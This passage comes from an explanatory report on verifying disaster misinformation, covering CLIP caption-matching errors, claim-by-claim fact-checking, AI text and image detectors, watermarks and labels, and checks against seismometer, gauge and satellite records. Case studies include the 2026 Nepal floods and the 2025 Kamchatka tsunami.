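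|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 40.2% | 27.8% |
| NegCLIP, trained on altered captions | 53.8% | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| CS-CLIP, the proposed repair | 76.4% | 73.6% | 79.2% |

CLIP scored the description with the wrong detail higher in about two-thirds of cases, and more often when the error was in how two things were related, such as elephants standing away from a log instead of near it. Kargi and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which uses pictures with whole captions and so doesn't force it to check each part of a caption. A plausible extra phrase can therefore raise the overall match score.

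CS-CLIP repairs CLIP by splitting captions during training. A language model breaks each caption into objects and relations and writes a slightly altered, wrong version of each, such as "white horse" for "brown horse". CS-CLIP learns to score the correct part above the wrong one, and after training it works in searches just as CLIP does. It still failed in about a quarter of the comparisons, and in about a third when a different language model wrote the wrong details or the photos came from another collection.

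If someone posts a genuine photo of a flooded street with the caption "a flooded street beside a collapsed bridge", a program that uses CLIP's score as evidence could rate the caption as better supported with the invented bridge than without it. Kargi and colleagues didn't test disaster pictures or complete fact-checking systems, so the size of the problem in those cases is unknown. It is safer to use the score to find pictures for a person to examine than to judge what the pictures show.

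### Judging each claim

For some single claims, a computer program can derive a verdict from stated evidence in steps that another program can check. Kekatos and colleagues describe one that rejected all 600 incorrect financial claims in a test, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92 of them. Similar methods could identify pairs of incident reports whose casualty figures can't both be right. However, the proof applies only to the formula the program receives, so if the original sentence is translated wrongly, the proof will look convincing but concern a different claim.

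A claim may mislead readers even if it has been correctly proved from true statements. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that people regularly infer more from a statement than logically follows. Suppose the engineers had kept the East Bridge open only to ambulances. "The East Bridge is open to vehicles" would then follow, since ambulances are vehicles, but a family in a car would think they could cross. The paper proposes using language models to catch such cases, because these models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

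Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested in part how well models do this, using 2,216 messages that professional fact-checkers had examined. The reference answers recorded what a reader would probably conclude from each message and how the message misled. Where the way of misleading was identified, invented or altered content was the main problem in only 16 percent of messages. The main problem was unsupported inference in 25 percent, exaggeration in 23 percent, omission in 18 percent and genuine material in the wrong context in 11 percent.

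Yi gave five AI models the claim and some context, such as who made it, when and where, but no pictures or evidence. Between 84 and 97 percent of their descriptions of what a reader would conclude matched the reference answer in meaning. The models did much worse at identifying how the message misled. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had an average F1 score of 0.52, and the weakest had 0.17. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. For genuine material in the wrong context, the category that covers misattributed disaster footage, no model scored above 0.523.

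The high figures measure agreement with reference answers, not with real readers. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models, helped prepare those answers, which human annotators then reviewed. Of the messages, 44 percent came from politicians or candidates, and only 3 percent concerned climate or the environment. Still, the contrast between the two tasks suggests that models could help check disaster posts. A model could first work out that people will take the flood post to mean "the East Bridge is a safe way out", and a checker could then verify that conclusion along with the five claims, which would restore the advice lost when the post was split.

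Fact-checkers need other sources to find what a claim leaves out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, built a system that looks for omissions by comparing a news item with similar items from the previous few days (three, in their example). On two large datasets, adding this comparison to existing detectors raised their F1 scores by an average of 5.4 percent. On the first morning of a sudden flood, the system would have little to compare, because earlier news wouldn't mention the flood.

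### Combining the judgments

Even if a checker has judged all five claims correctly, somebody still has to decide what to tell readers about the post. The rule they use can matter as much as the evidence. The table applies four rules to the flood post, and to a second version in which the bridge really is open and the only mistake is the river's height, 5.9 meters instead of 5.8:

| Rule | Bridge claim false | Only the river's height wrong |
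|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of claims | True | True |
| Every claim must be true | False | False |
| One label per post | "Mostly true", "half true" or "false information", depending on the scale | The same |

None of these rules distinguishes the post that could kill somebody from the one that is off by ten centimeters.

The share-of-claims score is also easy to manipulate. A post with t true claims and one false one scores t ÷ (t + 1). A post containing only the false claim about the bridge scores 0 percent, but adding four true claims raises the score to 80 percent, and adding nine raises it to 90. Anyone can copy true claims from official announcements, so a fabricator can raise the score without reducing the danger to people who believe the claim about the bridge.

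Requiring every claim to be true avoids this, but it also rejects many accurate posts that contain a lot of details. Suppose a checker confirms a true claim 90 percent of the time and wrongly accepts a false one 10 percent of the time, with independent errors. A completely true post with five claims then passes with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The post with the false bridge claim passes with a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7 percent. The rule stops most posts like the second one, but it also rejects 41 percent of fully accurate posts with five claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a mild version of this problem. Requiring evidence for every part of a claim slightly lowered performance, and the paper suggests this happened because minor, hard-to-verify details counted as much as the important ones.

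Published systems don't always settle on one rule. *CREDENCE* describes its main experiment as deciding the verdict by a majority of the single claims, but it explains its results on scientific statements with a stricter rule. Under that rule, one refuted claim refutes the whole statement, and if no claim is refuted, one unresolved claim leaves the statement unresolved. Given the same judgments of the flood post's five claims, the majority rule rates the post "true" and the stricter rule rates it "false".

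A middle label only helps if readers know what it means. In *REFLEX* (2025), the instructions for an automated checker use "half-true" both for claims that are partly true and for claims that the evidence can't settle. The difference matters to a driver who needs to know whether a bridge is closed or whether nobody has checked it. Professional fact-checkers' rating systems also vary, from six-point scales to written verdicts with no score, and Kekatos and colleagues found no agreed way to convert one into another.

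Yao and colleagues avoid a combined verdict by rating each false claim separately on whether affected people would be likely to believe it and whether believing it could do serious harm. They rated the false claim that Hurricane Milton had flooded Disney World as believable but fairly harmless, and the claim that the destruction of Disney World had exposed trafficking tunnels as not believable. Their example of a highly harmful claim was that the federal disaster agency was deliberately refusing aid, because people who believe it may not apply.

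A claim counted as believable if it resembled a realistic disaster event or ordinary disaster news, so the rating in effect measures how well the false detail fits the real disaster it is built on. The same three annotators rated 300 claims from each disaster. All three agreed on believability for 79 percent of the hurricane claims and 84 percent of the wildfire claims, and on harm for 82 and 76 percent, respectively. The ratings are trained annotators' estimates of what the public would believe, and Yao and colleagues didn't ask people who lived through the storms or fires.

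They then tested how well AI models could reproduce the majority ratings. The table shows the percentage of claims on which each model matched the annotators when it also saw some rated examples:

| | Believability | Harm | Both ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hurricanes** | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model | 76% | 74% | 57% |
| **Wildfires** | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 92% | 71% | 67% |
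| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 77% | 52% |

Yao and colleagues trained older text classifiers on the ratings. The classifiers got both ratings right for 27 to 50 percent of claims, and some of that apparent success came from guessing the more common category. On the wildfire claims, one classifier matched 79 percent of the believability ratings, but its agreement beyond chance was only 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

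Under this scheme, the closed bridge would count as believable and harmful, and the wrong river height as believable and harmless, so fact-checkers with time for only one would know to check the bridge. GPT-5.1 was much better at recognizing plausible claims than dangerous ones. More than a quarter of its harm ratings were wrong, so it might sometimes rank the closed bridge below a less harmful claim, such as a flooded theme park.

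## What AI detectors, labels and watermarks can establish

AI detectors, labels and origin marks concern how someone made a file, not whether its claims are true. A resident could have typed the flood post's false sentence about the East Bridge by hand, and the council could have used a chatbot to draft an accurate notice that the bridge was closed. A detector estimates whether AI made a file from patterns typical of machine output. A label is a statement from the person who posted the file or from the platform. An origin mark, such as a SynthID watermark, is added by the tool that made the file.

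Origin matters more for pictures than for sentences, because a picture of a broken bridge is evidence only if a camera recorded it, while a sentence about the bridge is true or false whoever wrote it. A reader who learns that AI made the picture should consider the claim as likely as it was before they saw the picture. In the earlier example of the flooded town, a reader whose estimate rose from 30 to 56 percent because of a post should go back to 30 percent if the post turns out to have relied on an AI image.

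### Detecting AI-written posts

*CrisisFake* tests whether software can tell who wrote a short post about a disaster. It compares 3,000 posts that people wrote about nine disasters between 2012 and 2017, including Hurricane Harvey and an earthquake in Mexico, with a proofread version, a factual AI version and an emotional AI version of each. The language model wrote the factual version using only a list of facts taken from the original post. In one example, a person wrote in slightly broken English that the Mexican death toll was 319. The proofread version fixed the grammar, the factual version gave the same toll in the style of a news flash, and the emotional version put "A worrying development" in front of it.

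The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Fourteen ready-made setups, combining three detection methods with several language models, scored between 0.402 and 0.517. Only two were above 0.5, so most rated the AI posts as slightly more human than the human ones. OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, scored 0.521.

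A detector also needs a threshold for flagging posts. The researchers set the thresholds on posts about other disasters, aiming to flag no more than 5 percent of human posts. The best of the fourteen setups then caught 3.6 percent of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 5.5 percent of the human ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.65, so a flag was weak evidence that a person had written the post. If 100 of 1,000 posts about a flood came from AI, this setup would flag about four of them and about 50 of the 900 posts by people.

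Retraining the last stage of OSM-Det on posts about other disasters raised its AUROC to 0.817, but the detector seems to have relied partly on surface features of the posts. About 11 percent of the AI posts, and none of the human ones, contained a stray "RT", the old sign for a retweet, because an earlier cleaning step had deleted invented usernames but left the "RT". Human posts also mentioned other users far more often. A simple program that used only seven such features, and none of the wording, scored 0.784 at telling the original human posts from the factual AI ones. On the same comparison, the retrained detector scored 0.733, which fell to 0.594 after the researchers removed the surface cues and trained it again.

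Without the cues, the detector still scored 0.735 across all four versions combined. It did so poorly on the factual AI posts that it must have recognized the emotional ones much more easily. AI wrote both and the facts were the same, so the detector was largely detecting a style. Proofreading hardly changed any detector's scores, which is reassuring for survivors who use a chatbot to tidy up a call for help.

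All the AI posts came from one fairly small model that the researchers had trained to write disaster posts, and other models may be easier or harder to detect. The posts also averaged only 13 to 17 words, which gives any detector little text to analyze, but many real disaster posts are just as short.

### Detecting AI-made images

Chrysidis and colleagues, whose dataset also supplied the virality figures above, ran a similar test on images from X. They combined the 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they had classed as AI-generated with an equal number of real but miscaptioned photos. They gave all of them to three specialized detectors (SPAI, RINE and BFree) and three general AI models that accept images. The last column below is the likelihood ratio of a flag, calculated from the two columns before it.

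| Tool | Correct overall | AI images flagged | Real photos flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 58% | 41% | 25% | 1.7 |
| RINE | 61% | 53% | 31% | 1.7 |
| BFree | 62% | 53% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | 70% | 31% | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66% | 52% | 21% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 55% | 15% | 3.7 |

These results are better than the ones for text, but a flag still leaves much doubt about whether a picture is AI-made. If a viewer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is, a flag from SPAI should raise that estimate to 42 percent, and a flag from GPT-5-mini should raise it to 61 percent.

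The tools also caught a smaller share of AI images as image generators improved. RINE caught 75 percent of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39 percent of those from late 2025. BFree's rate fell from 71 to 42 percent, Gemma's from 82 to 62 and Grok's from 61 to 46. The share of real photos they flagged stayed about the same, so a flag on a recent image is weaker evidence that it is AI-generated than the table suggests. Newer detectors may do better, but they will also have to detect images from newer generators.

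About one in ten of the labels used to calculate these figures is probably wrong, so even a perfect detector would have appeared to make mistakes. Gemma may have had an advantage because the researchers had used a version of the same model, given the Community Note, to help sort the images. As in the other data from X, the most convincing fakes may be missing.

For fabrications built on real disasters, the choice of photos in the test matters more than the tools' errors. All the real photos came from posts that note writers had called misleading, so even when a tool correctly classed a photo as real, the post it came from was still misleading.

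Fabrications built on real disasters may also be harder than average for the general models to detect. All three models recognized an AI picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, which the specialized detectors missed, and Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that the unlikely scene helped them. The same three models missed a picture of a man meant to be Joe Biden, which looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't recognize him. A picture of a flooded street also looks ordinary after a flood. This is only an inference from a few examples, because the study didn't examine disaster pictures separately.

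True details can make a generated picture more convincing. Wu and colleagues note that some image generators now search the web while generating a picture, so a picture of an incident that never happened can include a real street sign. Some can also keep a place or person the same across many pictures. Editors doubted the Pentagon picture partly because nobody had posted other angles, but now one person can generate a whole set of them.

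### The Nepal floods of August 2026

On the morning of 26 August 2026, a flash flood full of mud and rock swept down a valley on the border between Nepal and Tibet. The US Geological Survey thought a collapsing glacier had probably caused it. By the end of the month, the count was at least 616 dead and nearly 2,000 missing.

False posts appeared within hours. Two reporters at the Australian news agency AAP examined several of them, Nicholas the day after the flood in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster* and Atkinson the following week in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*. The table shows how varied the material was.

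| What people posted as Nepal | Where it came from | What refuted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Before and after" pictures of a town | An OpenAI image tool | Watermarks in the pictures |
| A wave hitting a village street | AI | A watermark; a man in the clip splits in two |
| A jet bombing a dam, as the cause of the flood | AI | The clip was online by 10 May |
| An elephant rescuing a man | Disputed | The clip was online on 9 August |
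| A mudslide in a town | A camera in Atami, Japan, in 2021 | An earlier copy |
| A mudslide hitting a village | A camera in Dharali, India, in 2025 | An earlier copy |
| The landslide, as the work of a US research station | A camera at the real disaster | The geologists' account of the cause |

A single fake can need several checks, as the before-and-after pictures of flood damage in Nepal did. A Facebook post that shared them named no place, but a copy on Instagram said they showed Trishuli Bazaar. For *FAKE Before And After Images Of Nepal Flood Damage* (2026), Lead Stories uploaded the combined picture and then each half to OpenAI's verification tool, which found a SynthID watermark all three times. The mark therefore didn't come from just one half. But a watermark can't show how much of a picture AI produced, so the halves could still have been retouched photos of a real town. Lead Stories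 therefore also compared them with the terrain of Trishuli Bazaar, which lies on a flood plain inside a bend of the river, and they didn't match. The flood did hit Trishuli, though, and Reuters photographed mud covering properties there that day.

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence that an image is AI-made than finding none is evidence that it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI images carry a readable watermark, and that the tool wrongly finds one in 1 of every 10,000 other images. Finding a watermark then multiplies the odds that the image is AI-made by 5,000, which raises a viewer's suspicion from 30 percent to near certainty. Finding none roughly halves the odds, which lowers the suspicion only to 18 percent. OpenAI's tool recognizes OpenAI's images and Google's recognizes Google's, so a checker may have to try several tools before a negative result lowers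 the suspicion even that much.

Fact-checkers disagreed about whether the elephant clip was AI-made. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026), a guide from the Indian site Climate Fact Checks, reports that a detection tool confirmed the clip as AI-made and that the movements in it were physically impossible. Atkinson treats it as real footage from the Indian state of Assam, where a local outlet had posted it on 9 August. Either way, the claim about Nepal is false, because a clip posted on 9 August can't show a flood on 26 August. According to Borkotoky, the checkers first noticed that no news outlet had reported such a rescue, then found the posting date, and used the detector last.

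A detector also can't identify a staged scene as false. During the floods in Assam that July, people shared a video that seemed to show the bodies of victims. According to Borkotoky, a reverse image search led to an Instagram user who regularly posts staged videos. The user had uploaded this one with a laughing emoji on 3 July, more than two weeks before the flood wave.

The last row of the table is the hardest case for any check of the file, because the footage was genuine, recent and from the right place, and only the claim about the cause was false. A landslide in the Chinese county of Pengshui on 17 July 2026 led to several falsehoods of this type. *Video of a Bus Plunging off the Nansha Bridge Is an AI Fake* (2026), from China's Internet Joint Rumor-Refuting Platform, carries a police bulletin describing them. One man posted a video of the rescue and called the disaster an earthquake.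 Another posted footage of the landslide as if it had happened in Xipeng, a different place. Two others wrote that an exploding fireworks warehouse had caused the landslide. The police account of these three cases doesn't mention AI.

Paula Dootson, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology quoted in SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026), said that mislabeled content is the most common kind of problem picture that response agencies deal with. She added that old footage can be harder to spot than AI-generated pictures, which may carry a label. Labels can also get lost as content spreads. According to SBS, early copies of the dam video carried an AI watermark, months before people used the video to explain the flood.

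### Real scenes that AI has altered

A finding that AI made a picture doesn't always mean that the picture is misleading. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, people shared a sharp photo of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand, and the AFP news agency found a SynthID watermark in the image. But AFP also found a blurry earlier version that matched it exactly, a video of the same scene, and satellite images that confirmed the location. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) concludes that the scene appears to be genuine and that the sharp photo may have been made from the blurry one.

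A second picture in the AFP report showed a huge fire near Erbil airport in Iraq. It also had a SynthID watermark and a real original, but the fire and smoke in the original were far smaller. A third came from a video of federal immigration agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis that January. Pretti was holding a phone in the grainy frame, but some people thought they saw a weapon in the AI-sharpened version. The finding "AI altered this picture" would be correct in all three cases, whether AI had distorted a pilot's hands, enlarged a fire or made a phone look to some people like a gun.

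Disaster videos can combine real and AI-generated material. On 2 February 2026, a bridge under construction in the Chinese province of Jiangsu collapsed into a river and killed five people. The next day, someone posted a video that supposedly showed the collapse, and a local television station in Inner Mongolia used parts of it in a news segment. Annie Lab's *Viral video of bridge collapse in Jiangsu province likely AI-generated* (2026) traces the video to a real photo taken during the bridge's construction, and AI probably generated the footage of the bridge falling.

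That June, a little plaster fell from a wall in a Shanghai metro station. Dushi Channel's *Woman Punished for False AI Video of Shanghai Metro Station* (2026), which repeats a police notice, reports that a woman in another province read about it and used AI to make a video of a large part of the station's ceiling collapsing. As with the picture of Black River Hospital, calling the video fake could lead people to think there had been no damage.

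In cases like these, comparing a picture with its original is more useful than finding out whether AI was used, because the comparison shows which details AI changed. The blurry photo showed that the pilot was real, and the first picture from Erbil showed the true size of the fire. A checker who can't find the original knows only that some details are unreliable.

### Genuine pictures that people dismiss

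After a UPS cargo plane crashed during takeoff in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, fake videos and articles about it spread immediately. X's assistant Grok also wrongly attributed a real photo of Governor Andy Beshear standing among the debris to an earlier disaster. Hicks reported both the fakes and Grok's error in *AI-powered software is helping misinformation spread online after disasters* for NPR, the American public radio network.

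A mistake like this is worse than no answer, because it gave the person who asked Grok a reason to disbelieve a genuine photo, from a source that seemed impartial. A governor's visit to a crash site has many witnesses, so others could correct the mistake. A resident who photographs a washed-out road in a village without power may have nobody to back up the picture, and the same wrong answer could go uncorrected.

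Someone who wants to reject a real photo, such as an official denying that a dam failed, can also try it in one detector after another. There is a good chance that one of them will call it AI-made. The six tools tested by Chrysidis and colleagues each flagged between 15 and 31 percent of real photos. If their mistakes were independent, 83 percent of real photos would be flagged by at least one tool. Their mistakes probably overlap, so the true share is lower, but it can't be less than the 31 percent that Gemma flagged on its own.

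As people learn that pictures can be fake, it gets easier to call a real one fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Evangelos Kanoulas, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP that people have begun to doubt even authentic images. AI-sharpened photos make this worse because the "improved" version of a real scene carries a watermark. Anyone who wants to deny the scene can point to the watermark and correctly say that AI produced the file.

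AI detectors can filter out genuine posts even when nobody is acting in bad faith. After Hurricane Harvey, people posted requests for rescue with their addresses, and researchers have since built software to find such messages among other posts. *CrisisFake* considers what would happen if responders used an AI detector to screen posts before they reached this kind of software. At its standard setting, the detector OSM-Det flagged 39 percent of the AI posts and 38 percent of the human ones. A rescue service that discarded every flagged post would lose more than a third of the real messages, and the share of fakes among the rest would hardly change.

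### What a label discloses

Several governments now require labels on AI content. China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025, and the European Union's transparency duties on 2 August 2026. Platforms also add their own labels. After the Nepal flood, Meta marked the before-and-after pictures as AI content, YouTube flagged a fake video of collapsing bridges, and an AI picture of rescuers on X had a "Made with AI" tag. Dozens of accounts still republished the before-and-after pictures as scenes from Nepal.

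The publisher of the Chongqing bridge-collapse video spent six days in detention even though the video had an AI label, according to reports by the state broadcaster CCTV and the newspaper *People's Daily* that Wu and colleagues cite. Viewers who knew the video was made with AI could still believe that a bridge had fallen, perhaps taking the video as an illustration, when no bridge had.

After an earthquake in Tibet, AI-generated images of a boy buried in rubble spread online. Newsgd's *Chinese netizen detained for fabricating link between AI-generated 'buried boy images'* reports that police in Qinghai province detained a person for connecting the images with the earthquake. The offense, as the report describes it, was the false connection. Without any mention of Tibet, the images would still have been AI-generated, but they would not have been presented as showing the earthquake.

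A disclaimer can also be easy to miss. One of the fake videos from Louisville showed firefighters struggling with a burning fuselage, and more than 1,000 people shared it. The disclaimer, that the video was for educational purposes only, was in the last sentence of the post. Someone who read that far would have had reason to doubt the footage, but would have needed another source to learn what had happened to the plane.

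## Checking disaster claims against seismometers, gauges and satellites

Seismometers and river gauges measure the event itself, unlike AI detectors and watermarks, which concern a file. Their records can therefore be used to check a claim whether it comes as a genuine photo, an AI video or a typed sentence. Official bodies publish many of these measurements within minutes, and a fact-checker can look up whether the ground shook or the river rose where a post claims it did. This makes instrument records very good at exposing disasters that never happened. They help less against fabrications built on real disasters, because the shaking or flooding usually did occur, unless the false detail is something an instrument measures.

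### The procedure

A check against an instrument record has four steps:

1. Extract the hazard, place, time, size and claimed effect from the post.
2. Choose an instrument that would have registered such an event, and query its official record.
3. Allow a margin in distance, time and size, because people describe places loosely and early measurements change.
4. For each single claim, return "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered by this instrument", along with the time of the query.

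*A toolbox to deal with misinformation in disaster risk management* (Vicari, Komendatova and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list of what a good crisis message contains: the type of hazard, the affected area, the time, the source and what people should do. A post that lacks most of these is hard to check and wouldn't be much use as a warning.

The procedure can check two of the five claims in the invented post about the flooded town. A gauge can support the claims that the river overflowed and that it peaked at 5.8 meters. It can't detect an open shelter, a flooded road or a closed bridge, so the procedure marks those three claims "not covered". A program without that third answer might report that the record supported everything it could check. That report would be true, but it could still lead a driver to take the East Bridge.

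The margin can be too narrow or too wide. The great Kamchatka earthquake of 2025 struck at 23:24 on 29 July in UTC, the standard time that earthquake catalogs use, when it was already 30 July in Kamchatka. Someone who searched a catalog only for the local date would miss one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded. A margin that is too wide will match almost anything. A Community Note from June 2024 responded to a post about earthquakes in 19 US states over five days. According to the note, preserved as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), nearly every five-day period includes earthquakes in 18 to 22 states if small ones are counted.

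Likelihood ratios show what this does to a search. Let d be the chance that the search finds a match if the claim is true, and f the chance that it finds one by coincidence if the claim is false. A match then has a likelihood ratio of d ÷ f, and an empty search has a ratio of (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f). With earthquakes in about 20 of 50 states, f is roughly 0.4 for the claim that there were tremors in some state this week. The other numbers here are invented:

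| Claim | d | f | Ratio if the search finds a match | Ratio if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 5 near a named city this morning | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 1/99 |
| Tremors somewhere in the state this week | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 1/6 |
| Flooding on a creek that has no gauge | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

For the creek, the nearest gauge is on a different river, which is high three times in ten whether or not the creek has flooded. Both ratios are therefore 1, and the search gives the checker no evidence either way. A workable definition of "not covered" is that both ratios are 1. "Contradicted" should mean that d is close to 1, so the instrument would almost certainly have registered the event if it had happened. The 0.4 figure is also an average over very different states. In a state with constant small earthquakes, a loose search will nearly always find a match.

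### What the instruments measure

The river gauges, tide gauges and weather radar below mainly cover the United States. The earthquake, buoy and satellite services reach much further, so American agencies could measure an earthquake and tsunami off Russia in 2025. The figures are typical values.

| Source and publisher | What it measures | How soon | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake catalog, US Geological Survey (USGS) | Time, place, depth and magnitude | Minutes; a seismologist reviews it later | One point, accurate to a few kilometers where stations are dense |
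| Shaking maps, USGS | Strength of shaking by area | Minutes, with updates over hours | About a kilometer, estimated between stations |
| River gauges, USGS | Water height, from which the USGS calculates flow | Readings every 15 to 60 minutes, published about hourly | One point on one river |
| Tide gauges, NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency | Sea level at the coast | Readings every few minutes | One point, often in a harbor |
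| Deep-ocean buoys (DART), NOAA | Water pressure on the seabed, converted to wave height | Minutes, by satellite | One point at sea, for waves of about a centimeter |
| Weather radar, National Weather Service | Echoes from rain and hail, and wind toward or away from the dish | A scan every 4 to 10 minutes | A few hundred meters, coarser with distance |
| Fire detections, NASA | Hot spots that satellites see | About three hours after a satellite passes | 375 meters |
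| Satellite radar flood maps, the EU's Copernicus program | Standing water, even through cloud | Hours after a pass, but passes can be days apart | 20 meters, with poor results in cities |

Software can query most of these records directly. For example, *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models* (2026) took its hourly river flows from a USGS API. Seismometer data can settle a claim about an earthquake before most people have seen it, but a radar satellite may not pass over a flood until the water has gone. Even a flood map with 20-meter resolution is too coarse to show whether a bridge pier has cracked.

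### The tremors and storms of September 2026

In September 2026, Facebook pages with names like Life In Indiana and Massachusetts Life posted AI-generated graphics about tremors. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes detailed satellite-style maps with the main roads and cities marked. The captions above them were copied from one post to the next, with only the names of the state and its cities changed. Several maps squashed the state to fit the vertical format, and none showed real seismic data.

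Extracting a checkable claim from these posts is the hard part of the procedure. The posts give a state but no epicenter, time of day or magnitude. They describe a "deep rolling vibration" that rattled windows in random pockets of the state, and include the lines "Some blamed thunder. Some blamed construction." Because they never quite claim there was an earthquake, an empty earthquake catalog can't refute them. They also include a stock sentence that officials had not confirmed a statewide event, which would be true on almost any day.

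A checker can at best take the posting date as the earthquake's time and "felt across the state" as its size. An earthquake felt in many separate towns would have to be of moderate size, and the catalog would certainly list it. Under this strict matching, the catalog contradicts the post. Loose matching could support the Oklahoma version, because Oklahoma often has small earthquakes that hardly anybody feels.

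*Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, a presentation by Stanley, Wardle and McBride, shows AI pictures labeled "M 6.6 Palm Springs September 8, 2005". The label gives a size, a place and a date, so one search of the earthquake catalog is enough to show that there was no such earthquake. The makers of the Facebook posts avoided this risk by leaving out those details.

Two days after its article on tremors, Lead Stories published another on AI-generated storm alerts. The alerts warned of flash floods, downed trees and power cuts, listed a state's main cities, and carried a colorful map that looked like weather radar. The Indiana map seemed to show a hurricane over a state hundreds of miles from the sea. An alert for Florida appeared when forecasters expected no hurricane there. The alerts also omitted the storm's path through neighboring states, where radar would show a storm large enough to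 cover all of Indiana.

Leaving out the date helped whoever made the alerts more than any other omission, because an undated post seems urgent for as long as it circulates. On the day the post appears, radar shows clear skies. But if a real thunderstorm crosses the state three weeks later, someone who sees the post that afternoon and checks the radar will find support for it. A false alert can become anchored to a real storm without anyone changing a word, so a checker needs to know when the post first went up as well as when they saw it.

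### Real earthquakes with other people's footage

On 16 July 2025, the USGS measured a magnitude 7.3 earthquake near Sand Point, Alaska. A TikTok video then presented nine clips as scenes from it. Lead Stories traced seven of them. Five came from outside the United States, including one of hikers knocked down by an earthquake in Taiwan in 2022, and the other two were older than the Alaska earthquake. A program that compared the caption with the USGS catalog would have marked the hazard, place, date and magnitude as "supported".

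The catalog also records the time of an earthquake to the second, which fact-checkers can compare with shadows, street lights or a clock on a wall in a video. In June 2026, after earthquakes in Venezuela, a post on X shared a video that supposedly showed laser beams scanning the ground just before the shaking. The recorded time was evidence against it, because the earthquakes struck shortly after 6 p.m., when it was still daylight. Lead Stories also found that the clip had been on TikTok for months. Comparing times can expose a fabrication only when the video shows the wrong time of day.

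### Kamchatka, July 2025

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, caused a tsunami that crossed the Pacific. An Instagram compilation with over 12,000 likes was presented as footage of it, with ten clips of fast water engulfing riverside and seaside communities. Full Fact's *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated* (2025) found that at least four of the clips were AI-made and had circulated a few weeks before the earthquake, in a video about real flash floods in Texas. The other six were probably AI-made as well.

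If the clips had been new, a checker would have had to compare them with measurements of the wave's amplitude and run-up. Amplitude is the height of the wave above the undisturbed sea at the instrument. Run-up is the height above sea level that the water reaches on land, and on a steep slope it can be far greater than the height of the wave itself.

| Place | Measurement | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ocean off Kamchatka | Amplitude at a buoy | 0.85 m |
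| Kahului, Hawaii | Amplitude at a tide gauge | 1.74 m |
| Crescent City, California | Amplitude at a tide gauge | 1.13 or 1.18 m |
| 550 km of coast nearest the source | Run-up, from surveys | Typically 5–10 m |
| Port of Severo-Kurilsk, Kuril Islands | Highest splash, from a survey | 17 m |
| Vestnik Bay, Kamchatka | Highest splash, from videos | 18 m |

The buoy figure comes from NOAA, whose researchers call it the second largest that any DART buoy has recorded. The National Weather Service's *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami* gives the figures for Kahului and Vestnik Bay and the lower figure for Crescent City. The higher Crescent City figure comes from the National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska. Official figures for the same harbor can differ by five centimeters, so a checker shouldn't call a post false over a gap of that size. The typical run-up comes from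 *Tsunami from the Mw 8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake of 29 July 2025*, a field study with more than 550 measurements.

Neither the 1.74 meters recorded in Hawaii nor the 17 meters found in Severo-Kurilsk is a sound test of AI-generated clips of the July 2025 Kamchatka tsunami, though the first might seem to contradict them and the second to support them. Hawaii is thousands of kilometers from the source, and *Limited impact of the July 29, 2025 Kamchatka tsunami* (Lorito, Romano and colleagues, 2026) explains why distant readings were a poor guide to this tsunami. Most of the slip on the fault was relatively deep, which put less energy into the ocean-wide wave, but some movement near the seabed raised the water on the nearest coasts about as high as in the great tsunami of 1952.

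The 17 meters measured at Severo-Kurilsk is easy to mistake for the height of a wave in the town. It was the highest point the water had splashed at the port, where Kotenko, Zaytsev and Pelinovsky (2025) walked the line of maximum flooding with a precise GPS receiver on 1 August. Fox, in *New satellite's observations close blind spot in tsunami science*, describes waves of more than 17 meters above sea level "in the Russian coastal town of Severo-Kurilsk", and a reader could picture a wall of water in the streets, as in the clips. But after the 1952 tsunami killed thousands of people there, the survivors rebuilt the town on higher ground, and Dengler (2025), in *A closer look at the Kamchatka tsunami*, reports that this kept it above the deepest flooding in 2025. The water damaged the harbor and a fish processing plant. *Kamtschatka Tsunami (Pazifikraum, Juli 2025)* (2025), a report by the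 German research center CEDIM, describes the port and fishing facilities as destroyed and the other tsunami damage as slight.

The highest water struck coasts where nobody lives, and the Russian government reported no deaths. This is good evidence against clips of people and cars disappearing under waves. But the gauges alone would not have provided this evidence, which also required a map of settlements, the history of one town and a casualty report.

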